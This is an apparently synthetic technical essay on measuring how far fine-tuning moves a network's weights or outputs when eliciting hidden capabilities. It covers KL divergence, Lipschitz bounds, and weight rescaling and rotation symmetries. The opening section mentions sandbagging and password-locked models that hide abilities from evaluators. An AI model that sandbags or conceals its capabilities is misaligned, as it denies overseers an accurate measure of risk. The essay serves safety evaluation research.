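# Weight-space and function-space distance as tests of minimal modification of a neural network

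## Why a test of capability needs a limit on how much the model is changed

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. A modern language model has billions of them. Training sets their values by running examples through the network and repeatedly adjusting each weight slightly in the direction that improves the output. The full list of weights is written θ. Training does not change the architecture, which specifies which numbers the network multiplies and adds and in which order, so two networks with the same architecture differ only in θ.

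Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network, usually on a narrow task and with much less data than the original training. It changes the network's weights from θ to θ′. Companies fine-tune language models to make them polite or good at answering legal questions. Evaluators also use fine-tuning to find out what a model can do, such as whether it can write convincing phishing emails or design toxic molecules, because its ordinary answers can be a poor guide to its capabilities.

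*When does capability elicitation bound risk*, a post on the Alignment Forum (a site for technical work on AI safety), gives several reasons why a model may perform below its ability on a test. The model may refuse because earlier training left it averse to harmful tasks. It may imitate what a human would write when it could do better. It may also "sandbag", which means doing badly on purpose to look safe. An evaluator who wants an upper bound on the danger therefore tries to bring the ability out, which is called elicitation. The two common methods are searching for better prompts and fine-tuning the model on the task.

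Fine-tuning seems to draw out hidden abilities better than prompting does. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* trained language models to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. These models are known to have the abilities, but an evaluator without the password doesn't see them. *The Elicitation Game* also used password-locked models to compare elicitation methods, and fine-tuning worked best. Few-shot prompting (putting solved examples in the prompt) and prefilling (writing the first words of the model's answer for it) worked passably. Activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the network's internal signals, was not effective.

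Fine-tuning can teach a model a new ability as well as reveal one it already had. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* remarks that somebody could probably train even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to misbehave whenever "2024" appears in its prompt. An evaluator who did so would learn very little about GPT-2. One precaution is to train on some tasks and test on different ones, but a model might then sandbag only on the test tasks. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a hidden ability and a missing one can look identical before fine-tuning, and that the score can rise during fine-tuning in both cases.

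### The trivialization problem

With no limit on fine-tuning, a test of capability would give the same result whatever weights the network starts with. Suppose a network has d weights, so that θ is a point in a space of d dimensions. For any other setting θ* of the same architecture, such as one that plays excellent chess, adding Δ = θ* − θ to θ gives θ*. This works for every starting θ because Δ can be any change.

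The claim "this model could play chess after some change to its weights" is true exactly when some setting of the architecture's weights plays chess, so it doesn't depend on the model's current weights θ. If the claim is true of a trained model, it is also true of a network with the same architecture and random weights that has never seen a chess game, and of one whose weights are all zero. By this test, every network has every ability that its architecture can express, whatever its current weights.

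Evaluators run a particular training algorithm on finite data, which may never reach θ*, rather than adding an arbitrary Δ. Even so, ordinary fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour a great deal. *Quantifying Adaptability in Pre-trained Language Models with 500 Tasks* (2021) reports that fine-tuned models eventually memorised every type of task perfectly, including entirely random associations between words, which nobody would say the original models already knew. This result concerns memorising a training set, and random pairs have no pattern that could carry over to new cases, so it doesn't show that fine-tuning can install any skill. But it means that success on the trained items is no evidence of what the original model could do unless something else is constrained.

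The same experiments also tested prompt-tuning, which trains a small set of added input numbers and leaves the network unchanged. It was much worse at memorising arbitrary pairs, but it generalised almost as well as full fine-tuning on the simplest class of tasks. So restricting the change can, at least sometimes, prevent rote learning without preventing much else.

### What "can" means for a model

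In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose a conditional analysis in which, roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". The scare quotes are theirs, and they don't assume that models have intentions. In the full version, a model is able to do X if there are some background conditions (a prompt format, a way of sampling the output) under which, reliably across many questions, the output succeeds at X whenever the best explanation of the output is that it is directed at doing X.

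Harding and Sharadin suggest testing whether an output is directed at X by changing the input. The output should change when the change is relevant to X and stay the same when it isn't. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is right, but the model would still give 57 if 23 were changed to 24, so it wasn't adding. Without this requirement, the phrase "there are some background conditions" would also make the test of capability trivial, because a prompt that contains the answer would prove that the model can do anything.

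The conditional analysis does not settle whether a network had a capability before fine-tuning. If a randomly initialized network is trained until it can add, its answers will change when the numbers change but not when the wording does. By the conditional analysis, it then tries to add and succeeds. That is surely correct, but it is a verdict about the trained network, not the random one.

Harding and Sharadin hold that fine-tuning produces a second model with its own abilities. They add that tuning an old model differs only in degree from training a new one that happens to start from the old weights. Fine-tuning can still give indirect evidence about the original model. If very little compute, relative to the original training, is enough to make the model succeed, that is some reason to think the original already had the ability, and the compute required might serve as a measure of how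 hard the ability is to elicit. They leave what counts as "very little" to future work.

They reason similarly about reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training that steers a model toward answers people prefer. They argue that it leaves a model's underlying ability to produce hate speech intact, even though the model now almost never does so. Among their reasons are that it involves few updates compared with the earlier training, and that the usual algorithms penalise large shifts in the model's output distribution. Both reasons depend on the change being small, so the account needs a measure of distance. It uses two informal ones, the number of updates and the shift in the output distribution.

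Philosophers also distinguish having an ability from being able to acquire it. A child who has never touched a piano can't play, however fast she would learn. Robb (2020), in *Talent dispositionalism*, describes talent as an ability to acquire another ability, and says that the talented pianist reaches the same standard as others with less effort and support. Unlimited fine-tuning tests only whether a model can acquire an ability, and only in the weakest sense, since it allows any amount of training.

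### The general form of the remedy

The obvious repair is to cap the change:

> A model with weights θ has the capability if there is some θ′ with D(θ, θ′) ≤ ε such that the model with weights θ′ performs the target task to standard τ.

D is a distance between two models, ε is the largest distance allowed, and τ is the pass mark. The bounded criterion follows an old pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes a family of theories on which an agent is able to do something if she does it in some possible world that satisfies a condition C. It calls this a template for analyses, and different theories propose different conditions for C. In the bounded criterion, the possible worlds are other settings of the weights, and C is "within ε of θ".

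The criterion for passing a capability test must be chosen carefully even when the weights are unchanged. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, note that a language model gives a nonzero probability to a great many strings of text, so the mere possibility of an output does not show that the model has a capability. With enough attempts, almost any answer turns up. They ask instead what a model can produce within finite budgets for sampling, search, training and divergence from the original model, and they want those budgets stated with any claim about capability.

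*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) treats a problem as out of a model's reach if 128 attempts all fail, and as feasible only if the success probability exceeds a set margin. 128 straight failures put the true success rate below about 2.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) also requires that performance hold up when the question is slightly reworded. These choices are somewhat arbitrary, but an evaluator can state them briefly and others can check them.

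The allowance ε is harder to choose. At ε = 0, the test counts only what the unmodified model can do. *The Master Key Hypothesis* comes close to this when it calls a capability latent if prompting or steering brings it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training. Evaluators who applied that rule to a password-locked model without finding the password would record an ability as absent even though the model's makers know it is there. If ε is unlimited, the trivialization problem returns in full. Raising ε can add capabilities to the list but never remove one. Each task therefore has a critical value, the distance from θ to the nearest parameter setting that passes, and the criterion is met if that value is within ε.

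One could report the critical value without setting a cap. This would allow comparisons, such as "this model is closer to playing chess than that one", without deciding whether either model can play chess. The comparisons would still depend on the choice of D.

### Weight distance and output divergence

The simplest candidate for D compares the weights themselves. Weight distance, by default, is the Euclidean or L2 norm of the difference:

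> ‖θ′ − θ‖ = √( Σᵢ (θ′ᵢ − θᵢ)² )

The distance between two models in weight space is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding weights. Changing one weight by 1 gives a distance of 1, and so does changing a million weights by 0.001 each.

Output divergence ignores the weights and compares what the two networks produce. Somebody chooses a set of inputs, the reference data, runs both networks on each input, and averages the difference between their outputs. A language model's output at each step is a list of probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the standard way to compare two such lists is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence:

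> KL(P ‖ Q) = Σᵢ Pᵢ ln(Pᵢ / Qᵢ)

Suppose the original model gives three possible tokens the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and fine-tuning changes these to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The first token contributes 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.6), about 0.108. The second contributes 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.3), about −0.081. The third contributes nothing because its probability is unchanged. The sum is about 0.027 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), or about 0.039 bits after dividing by ln 2.

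Donoway and colleagues explain that a model that predicts text well can also compress it well. The KL divergence is the extra code length per token when text drawn from P is encoded with a code optimized for Q. For one token, 0.027 nats is tiny, but if a shift of that size occurs at every step of a 100-token answer, the total is 2.7 nats. Anyone setting a cap on divergence therefore has to specify whether it applies per token or per answer.

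The order of the two models also matters. Swapping P and Q in the example gives 0.029, which is almost the same value, but the difference can be very large when one model often produces something that the other almost never does. The training penalty that Li and Liu discuss puts the fine-tuned model first, whereas the example puts it second.

A hypothetical example shows how these choices can change the test's result. A model refuses 99 per cent of chemistry questions, and the smallest change that makes it useful for chemistry reduces refusals to 1 per cent. If the only outcomes counted are "refuses" and "answers", the divergence on chemistry questions is about 4.5 nats. If one in a thousand reference inputs is a chemistry question and behaviour on the rest doesn't change, the average divergence is 0.0045 nats. With a limit ε of 0.1 nats, the model lacks the capability when divergence is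 measured on chemistry questions alone, but has it when divergence is averaged over all the reference inputs. Weight distance would give a third figure, in different units, which can't be calculated from either divergence.

There are other ways to limit or measure the change besides weight-space and function-space distance. Some proposals restrict which weights may change or how many, and Donoway and colleagues measure the information that fine-tuning moves from the training data into the weights.

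### Four demands on a distance

A distance and its cap should meet four demands if a verdict about capability is to rest on them.

1. Networks that behave identically should get the same verdict. Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its weights and architecture and gloss this as "the function they compute", but the two come apart, because some changes to the weights leave every output as it was. It would be odd to credit one of two such networks with a hidden ability and deny it to the other. The demand does have a price. Picture a network with a complete chess-playing part whose signal it multiplies by zero. On every input it matches a network with no such part, though changing a single weight would release the chess. Anyone who thinks of capabilities as internal machinery will want to tell those two apart. The demand is on firmest ground where the networks differ only in how they lay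 out the same machinery.

2. Abilities that the fine-tuning taught should fall outside the cap. Random word pairs make a clean test, provided that someone draws them after the original training has ended, since the model can't already contain them.

3. Abilities that the fine-tuning merely revealed should fall inside it. Password-locked models supply the test cases, because their makers know what is hidden.

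4. Evaluators should be able to measure it. Weight distance takes one subtraction, for anyone who has both sets of weights. Output divergence takes reference data and a run of each model. The harder part is the phrase "there is some θ′", because nobody can search every setting within ε. A fine-tuning run finds one setting. If it passes the task under the cap, the criterion is met. If it fails, a better run might have passed.

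To meet the second and third demands, ε must be large enough to allow changes that reveal existing abilities but small enough to rule out changes that teach new ones. A single value can do both only if, under the chosen distance, revealing abilities takes a smaller change to the original model than teaching them. No definition guarantees this, and it may hold for one distance but not another.

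## The case for limiting how far the weights move

The intuition behind weight distance is that a model needs internal machinery for each ability, and that this machinery must be stored in the weights. To play chess well, for example, a model must track the pieces, identify legal moves and evaluate positions. If a tiny change to the weights turns a model that loses every game into a strong player, the change was presumably too small to contain the machinery for this, so the model already had it and fine-tuning only connected it to the output.

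Harding and Sharadin give a philosophical reason for looking at the weights, though they don't propose measuring distances between them. They borrow the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance. In their example, a man called Kevin can tell genuine Ming vases from forgeries. He makes mistakes in a badly lit room, but he still has the ability, because it is in his head. The closest equivalent in a model is its weights, which stay the same while prompts and sampling methods vary.

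The criterion that an ability was already there if a small weight change brings it out seems to have no standard published statement. It is a reconstruction from how researchers talk and what they measure. They often call an ability shallow or deeply buried depending on how much fine-tuning it takes to bring it out. The nearest formal definitions limit the amount of data or the number of trained parameters rather than distance. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) counts an existing capability as relevant to a new task if fine-tuning can adapt it to that task with far less data than the original training used. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* counts trained parameters.

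Researchers discuss small weight changes mostly in work on particular training methods. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing literature that likens reinforcement learning to a scalpel rather than a hammer, on the grounds that it amplifies what a model can already do. Part of the evidence is how little the parameters change. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) uses L2 distance to predict whether small image classifiers will recover examples they were trained to forget.

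### Four ways to measure a change

Take a layer with only four weights, in a matrix W whose rows are (6, 0) and (0, 8). Here are three changes that fine-tuning might make to it:

| Change added to W | L2 | L1 | Spectral norm | Relative L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: rows (0.3, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.3) | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 6% |
| B: rows (0.3, 0.3) and (0.3, −0.3) | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.42 | 6% |
| C: rows (0.6, 0) and (0, 0) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6% |

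The L2 norm of the change is the weight distance defined earlier, which many papers call the Frobenius norm for a matrix. The L1 norm is the sum of the entries' absolute values, so it is larger for a change spread over many weights than for a concentrated one with the same L2 norm. The relative distance is the L2 norm of the change divided by the L2 norm of the original matrix, which is 10 here.

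The spectral norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch any input vector. Change A turns the input (1, 1) into (0.6, 0.6), multiplying its length by 0.6. Change B has entries of the same size, but they partly cancel, and it multiplies the length of every input by 0.42. The spectral norm is therefore the best guide to how much a change could disturb the layer's output. It applies to one matrix at a time, so measuring a whole network requires choosing how to combine the layers.

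### Advantages, and an older practice

The weight distance between θ and θ′ can be computed without reference data, so it doesn't depend on which questions the model will be asked. In the chemistry example above, the model passed or failed the function-space test depending on which questions went into the average.

Weight distance can also detect changes that affect only untested inputs. Suppose someone fine-tunes a model to behave oddly only when a secret phrase appears in the prompt. On reference data without the phrase, the output divergence could be zero. The weight distance would still be above zero, although it wouldn't show what the change does. Only a distance of exactly zero guarantees identical behaviour on every input.

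Learning theory also gives a reason to limit how far the weights move. When training searches a smaller region of weights, it can reach fewer functions and has less room to fit chance patterns in the training data. *Distance-Based Regularisation of Deep Networks for Fine-Tuning* (2020) concludes from such an analysis that fine-tuning should search only within a set distance of the pretrained weights for the model to work on new examples. In a capability test, a tight cap on that distance should therefore make it harder for a model to pass by memorising.

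Machine-learning practitioners were limiting weight movement well before anyone used it to think about hidden abilities. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, cite work going back to 2017 that constrains weight updates so that a network won't lose old skills while learning new ones. A simple version is L2-SP, from 2018, which adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

> training loss + λ · ‖θ − θ₀‖²

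Here θ₀ is the starting point and λ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. The penalty discourages large moves but doesn't forbid them. *Distance-Based Regularisation* also describes a hard limit, which training enforces by moving the weights back inside the allowed region whenever a step takes them out. An evaluator could use the same technique to search for a θ′ within ε of θ.

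These methods have side effects that matter for a capability test. *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution* (2023) tracked an image model during L2-SP training and found that its features first moved away from the original model's and then back towards them, so the result depends on when training stops. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) points out that the penalty can interfere when a task needs small but real changes to the pretrained weights.

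The same paper also proves that a two-layer network can learn new features while leaving its pretrained representation almost unchanged, if its inner layer learns more slowly than its outer one. Finding that representation nearly intact is therefore not evidence that fine-tuning added no new features. The proof does not establish that the total weight distance stays small.

### The argument from smoothness

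A network's output normally varies continuously with its weights, so a short enough step can change the output only a little. The Lipschitz inequality puts a number on this:

> ‖f(x; θ′) − f(x; θ)‖ ≤ L · ‖θ′ − θ‖

f(x; θ) is the network's output on input x, and L, the Lipschitz constant, is the fastest rate at which the output can change as the weights move. If L is 10 and the weights move by 0.01, the output moves by at most 0.1. If a modest L held for all inputs, a single subtraction would limit the change in behaviour everywhere.

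For a single layer, limiting the weight change also limits the output change. Adding Δ to the matrix W changes the output by Δx, whose length is at most the spectral norm of Δ times the length of x. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) derives exact formulas for the smallest weight change that flips a classifier's answer in simple networks. In the simplest case, a linear layer scores two possible answers, and the winner leads by a margin m. The smallest change that erases this lead shifts the two rows of weights in opposite directions along x and has L2 norm m / (√2 · ‖x‖). With a lead of 3 and an input of length 10, that is about 0.21. Any smaller change to the layer cannot change the answer on that input.

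Depth ruins the guarantee. Take a network of n layers, each of which multiplies its input by a matrix with spectral norm s and then sets negative numbers to zero, a step that never enlarges a difference. A disturbance in an early layer passes through all the later ones, and each can enlarge it by a factor of up to s. If fine-tuning changes every matrix by at most a fraction r of its spectral norm, adding up the contributions gives:

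> change in output ≤ sⁿ · [(1 + r)ⁿ − 1] · ‖x‖

With 32 layers and a 1 per cent change in each, the bracket comes to 0.37. If s is 1, the output can change by at most 0.37 times the length of the input, which is a useful limit. If s is 2, sⁿ is about 4.3 billion and the limit is 1.6 billion times the length of the input. The inequality is still true, but the limit is too large to be useful. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, have a more complicated structure, but worst-case factors multiply through their layers in the same way.

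The bound is so loose because it assumes that every layer amplifies the disturbance as much as it can, which rarely happens in practice. In *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, Wang (2026) reports that the effects of the differences between original and fine-tuned language models grew at most linearly through the interior of the network. Measurements like this could be used to estimate a much smaller L. But a measured L holds only for the inputs used to measure it, so weight distance would then need reference data after all.

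Even a tight Lipschitz bound would not let the criterion distinguish unlocking a skill from teaching it, because the bound limits only how much behaviour can change, not how the change is produced. Unlocking a password-locked model takes its answers from weak to strong, and teaching the same skill to a model that lacks it may change the outputs by the same amount. A bound strict enough to rule out the teaching would then rule out the unlocking as well. The criterion's real support is the idea that the machinery for a skill takes up room in the weights, which a Lipschitz inequality does not address.

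Another complication is that evaluators reach θ′ by training, which can magnify small differences. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) describes an experiment that altered a partly trained model's weights by 10⁻⁵, then trained the altered and unaltered copies for another 200 steps. The copies ended up with similar average loss, but they disagreed on the most likely next token 35.7 per cent of the time and on 16.2 per cent of benchmark answers. This doesn't test the inequality, because the experimenters chose a sensitive moment in training and the later steps moved the weights further. But it suggests that the θ′ an evaluator finds, and its distance from θ, may depend partly on chance.

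### How far fine-tuning moves the weights

In an early study, *How fine can fine-tuning be?*, Radiya-Dixit and Wang (2020) fine-tuned BERT, a language model with 109 million parameters, on a standard set of language tasks. They found L1 distances of 0.1 to 3.3 from the pretrained weights, compared with about 17 to 20 between two random initializations. Training took 234 steps on the task with the shortest distance and 36,816 on the task with the longest. The measured distance therefore depends partly on how long the model was trained, and is only an upper limit on the distance necessary.

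For recent models, Wang compared eight "base" models, which have had only their original training on text, with the "instruct" versions that their developers fine-tuned to follow instructions. Wang averaged the relative L2 change across weight matrices. Meng and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate supplied answers, with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for correct answers of its own, using the same amount of data and number of steps for both. Their L1 ratio divides by the sum of both models' norms, so the table doubles it to give the change as an approximate fraction of the original.

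| Training | Model | Size of change relative to the original weights | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base to instruct | Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.6% (L2) | Wang |
| Base to instruct | Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5% (L2) | Wang |
| Base to instruct | Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5% (L2) | Wang |
| Base to instruct | Llama-3.2-1B | 15.6% (L2) | Wang |
| Continued pretraining on code or mathematics | Four Qwen2.5 derivatives | 31% to 83% (L2) | Wang |
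| Reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.29% (L1) | Meng and colleagues |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.69% (L1) | Meng and colleagues |
| Reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.27% (L1) | Meng and colleagues |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1.9% (L1) | Meng and colleagues |

(The 83 per cent comes from Wang's table of results; the accompanying text gives 47 per cent as the top of the range.)

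In the comparison by Meng and colleagues, reinforcement learning moved the weights less than half as far as supervised fine-tuning did in one model, and about a seventh as far in the other. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) also found that reinforcement learning moved a 4-billion-parameter model much less than the preceding supervised training had. But *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) found that in variants of Qwen3-14B, the total weight change from reinforcement learning was only slightly smaller than that from one kind of supervised training and about equal to that from another.

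The small numbers can't support the weight-distance criterion by showing that reinforcement learning mostly reveals abilities, because that reading already assumes that small changes reveal abilities and large ones teach them. Meng and colleagues have some separate evidence from the points in a text where the original and trained models gave very different predictions for the next token. With one reinforcement-learning method, the trained model's most probable token had a probability below 1 per cent in the original model at only about 5 per cent of those points. So the training mostly promoted tokens that were already plausible under the original model.

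Wang's interpolation test is probably the best evidence that distance can mark a real boundary. Wang moved the weights in a straight line from each fine-tuned model back to its base model and measured the loss of the blended models on Wikipedia text. For four instruct models, the loss only fell along the way. For the coding and mathematics derivatives of Qwen2.5-1.5B, it rose by 6.7 to 7.8 nats. A rise of 7 nats means that the typical probability of the correct token drops by a factor of about 1,100. Long training on code or mathematics plausibly teaches a model more than instruction tuning does, so the difference fits the criterion. The boundary is not clean, however, because the loss also rose by about 2.7 nats for Llama-3.2-1B, whose fine-tuning was ordinary instruction tuning.

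### Choosing a value for ε

On Wang's figures, a cap of 20 per cent would separate all eight instruct models from all four continued-pretraining models. But instruction tuning moved the weights of Qwen2.5-7B by only 1.5 per cent. Under a 20 per cent cap, an evaluator could move them thirteen times as far and still attribute the resulting behaviour to the base model. A cap of 2 per cent would be strict for Qwen2.5-7B, but it would exclude the ordinary instruction tuning of Llama-3.2-1B, which moved the weights nearly eight times as far as that cap allows.

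Absolute distances are even harder to compare between models. If every weight in a 7-billion-parameter model moves by 0.00001, the L2 distance is 0.84 and the L1 distance is 70,000. The same movement in a model ten times larger gives 2.6 and 700,000. Dividing by the original norm corrects for the number of weights, but not for how sensitive the model is to changes in them. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) proves, for a simplified model made of two matrices, that once pretraining passes a certain point, random noise of a fixed size does more damage the longer pretraining continues. Two models with the same architecture can therefore respond very differently to the same ε. Even the relative distance can change when someone rescales the weights in a way that leaves every output unchanged.

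Evaluators could instead calibrate ε separately for each model. They might fine-tune the model on freshly drawn random word pairs, measure how far the weights have moved once it has memorised them, and set the cap just below that distance. But it is hard to decide how many pairs to use. Memorising ten pairs probably moves the weights much less than memorising ten thousand, and a cap low enough to prevent the model from memorising ten might also rule out the change that unlocks a password-locked model.

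## The objection that weight distance can change while behaviour does not

A function-preserving transformation changes a network's weights but leaves its output the same on every possible input. All the common architectures allow such transformations, usually in enormous numbers. A capability test is supposed to measure what a model can do, so it is awkward if one of these transformations can change the result.

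The mild form of the objection is that two networks that behave identically can lie far apart in weight space. The severe form is that a test based on weight distance can therefore count one of them as a minimal modification and reject the other.

### Ways to rewrite a network

The simplest transformation is rescaling. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. Doubling the weights that feed into the unit doubles its output, and halving the weights that carry the output onward cancels the doubling. Any positive factor works in place of 2, and each unit can have its own.

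The rescaling argument comes from *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017), which used it to challenge some researchers' proposal that flatness explains why networks do well on new data. Networks that do well tend to sit at "flat minima", where the training loss stays low if the weights move a little in any direction. The paper showed that rescaling can make a flat minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing the function. One of its constructions shrinks the first layer until its norm is a small number ε and enlarges the second layer to compensate. The rescaled network behaves exactly like the original, but a step of length ε can set its first layer to zero, after which it gives the same output for every input.

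Most recent language models don't use plain ReLU units, but their weights can still be rescaled without changing their output. Kim (2026) lists several ways to do this in *Same Function, Different Gradients*. In Llama-style models, for example, each hidden unit multiplies two signals, and scaling one of them by c and the unit's outgoing weights by 1/c leaves the output unchanged.

Permuting hidden units also changes a network's weights without changing its function, because the units have no fixed order. Suppose one unit has input weight 1 and output weight 5, and another has −3 and 2. If they swap places and keep their own connections, the network computes the same sum in a different order. The four weights have an L2 norm of about 6.2, and the swap moves them by about 7.1. A layer of 1,000 units has about 4 × 10²⁵⁶⁷ possible orders. The attention heads of a transformer can swap places too.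 Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, note that this freedom can make functionally identical models look distant in weight space. Researchers who want to compare or blend separately trained networks therefore often match up the units first.

Rotating a transformer's internal coordinates changes its weights but not its output. A transformer keeps a list of several thousand numbers for each token, and each block reads this list and adds something to it. If every matrix that writes to the list also rotates its output by the same rotation matrix Q, and every matrix that reads from the list first undoes that rotation, the blocks receive the same information as before. Rotation doesn't interfere with the normalization step between blocks, which divides the list by its length, because rotation preserves length. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues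 (2024) prove in *SliceGPT* that the rotated network is equivalent to the original. Normalization usually also multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale, so they first fold those scales into the neighbouring matrices, which doesn't change the output.

This invariance has practical uses. Ashkboos and colleagues rotate language models so that the least important coordinates come last, then delete those coordinates to make the models smaller. *QuaRot* (2024) uses the same invariance to help run models at 4-bit precision.

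How far does a rotation move the weights? For a weight matrix W, the squared distance is

> ‖WQ − W‖² = ‖WQ‖² + ‖W‖² − 2⟨WQ, W⟩ = 2‖W‖² − 2⟨WQ, W⟩

where ⟨WQ, W⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. For a random rotation this sum averages zero, and in thousands of dimensions it is nearly always tiny compared with ‖W‖². The distance is therefore about √2, or 1.41, times the norm of W. In Wang's measurements, instruction tuning moved the weights by 0.6 to 15.6 per cent, and continued pretraining moved them by up to 83 per cent. A random rotation moves them by 141 per cent and changes nothing about what the model does.

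The last transformation mixes the query and key matrices inside an attention head. To work out how much one token should draw on another, the head multiplies the first token's numbers x by a query matrix W_Q and the second token's numbers y by a key matrix W_K, and takes the dot product of the results:

> score = x W_Q W_Kᵀ yᵀ

A head's attention scores depend on W_Q and W_K only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ, so replacing W_Q with W_Q M and W_K with W_K (M⁻¹)ᵀ, for any invertible matrix M, leaves the scores unchanged. Similarly, the value and output matrices determine what the head passes on, but only their product is identifiable from the head's output, according to *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026).

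Many current models use rotary position encoding, which rotates the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position. Tran and colleagues show that this restricts M to rotating and scaling pairs of coordinates. In a head with 128 dimensions, M then has 128 free parameters instead of 16,384. But scaling can still change the weights without changing behaviour, and the restriction doesn't apply to the value and output matrices.

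### Which transformations can change the verdict

Permutations and rotations preserve lengths. If T is either of them, then for any two settings of the weights θ and θ*,

> ‖Tθ − Tθ*‖ = ‖θ − θ*‖

Suppose θ* is the nearest setting to θ that passes the test. Then Tθ* also passes, because it behaves like θ*, and it is as far from Tθ as θ* is from θ. No passing setting can be nearer to Tθ, because applying the inverse of T to it would give a passing setting nearer to θ than θ* is. The distance to the nearest passing setting is therefore the same for θ and Tθ, and so is the verdict.

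This makes the mild form of the objection fairly harmless to the criterion, which asks whether *some* passing θ′ lies within ε. Extra copies of θ′ far away in weight space do not affect the answer. They do matter when measuring the distance between two particular models. Someone who received a rotated copy of an ordinary instruct model would measure a distance of about 141 per cent from the base model, and might think the developers had trained it from scratch.

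Rescaling and invertible mixing don't preserve lengths, and they can change the verdict.

| Transformation | Preserves L2 distances | Can put identical networks far apart | Can give identical networks different verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permuting units or heads | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rotating internal coordinates | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rescaling | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mixing queries and keys | Only if M is a rotation | Yes | Yes |

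The table holds for the L2 norm. Rotation doesn't preserve the L1 norm. For example, rotating (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), which raises the L1 norm from 1 to 1.41. An evaluator who uses L1 distance can therefore get different verdicts for rotated copies as well.

### A network with two weights

The severe form already appears in a network with one hidden unit and two weights, a and b:

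> f(x) = a · max(0, bx)

As long as b is positive, f(x) equals ab · max(0, x), so only the product ab affects the output. Suppose the network currently has ab = 1 and the target task requires 2 · max(0, x). The weights that meet this requirement are the points on the curve ab = 2 where a and b are both positive.

The nearest of these points to (1, 1) is (√2, √2), which moves each weight by 0.414, for a distance of 0.586. The setting (10, 0.1) computes the same function as (1, 1), but from there, raising b from 0.1 to 0.2 is enough, a distance of only 0.1.

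| Starting weights (a, b) | Nearest weights that pass | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1.41, 1.41) | 0.586 |
| (2, 0.5) | (2.18, 0.92) | 0.455 |
| (10, 0.1) | (10.00, 0.20) | 0.100 |
| (100, 0.01) | (100.00, 0.02) | 0.010 |

All four starting points give the same output on every input. Yet with ε = 0.2, the last two meet the criterion for being able to double their output and the first two don't. A smaller ε doesn't help, because for any ε above zero, a more lopsided copy passes.

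### The trivialization problem returns

The same thing happens in larger networks. Take a two-layer ReLU network with any number of hidden units, a single output and no bias on that output:

> f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ · max(0, wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

Unit j has input weights wⱼ, a bias bⱼ and an output weight aⱼ. Dividing every aⱼ by a small positive number λ and multiplying every wⱼ and bⱼ by λ leaves the function unchanged.

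Now take any target network of the same shape, with weights wⱼ*, bⱼ* and aⱼ*, and suppose that aⱼ* has the same sign as aⱼ for every unit. The ratio rⱼ = aⱼ*/aⱼ is then positive, so rescaling can give the target network the output weights aⱼ/λ as well. Its input weights become λrⱼwⱼ* and its biases λrⱼbⱼ*. The two networks now have identical output weights, and the distance between them comes from the input side alone:

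> distance = λ · √( Σⱼ [ ‖rⱼwⱼ* − wⱼ‖² + (rⱼbⱼ* − bⱼ)² ] )

The square root doesn't depend on λ. If it equals 1,000 and ε is 0.1, any λ below 0.0001 brings the target within a distance of ε. The two-weight network at (10, 0.1) is an example with λ = 0.1.

The condition on signs is weak. Hidden units can swap places, so only the number of positive and negative output weights matters. Setting a surplus unit's input weights and bias to zero switches it off, and the weight distance this adds also shrinks with λ. A randomly initialized network with 500 positive and 500 negative output weights therefore has an identically behaving copy within ε of any target that needs no more than 500 of each, so the trivialization problem recurs with a cap in place.

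The derivation covers fewer cases when the network has many outputs. Each hidden unit then has a list of output weights, and the target's list must be a positive multiple of the original's, which is a much stronger condition than matching signs.

Llama-style language models usually have no biases, but the learned scales in their normalization steps make it possible to change the weights without changing the outputs. Ashkboos and colleagues fold these scales into the neighbouring matrices, and the same step works in reverse. Suppose every weight matrix in the model is multiplied by a positive number λ less than 1, and every normalization scale is divided by λ. For the matrices that read the model's internal list of numbers, the two changes cancel. The matrices that write to the list now make its numbers smaller, but the next normalization divides the list by its overall size, which removes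 the difference. The outputs therefore stay the same, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that the software adds to avoid dividing by zero, which would have to shrink too.
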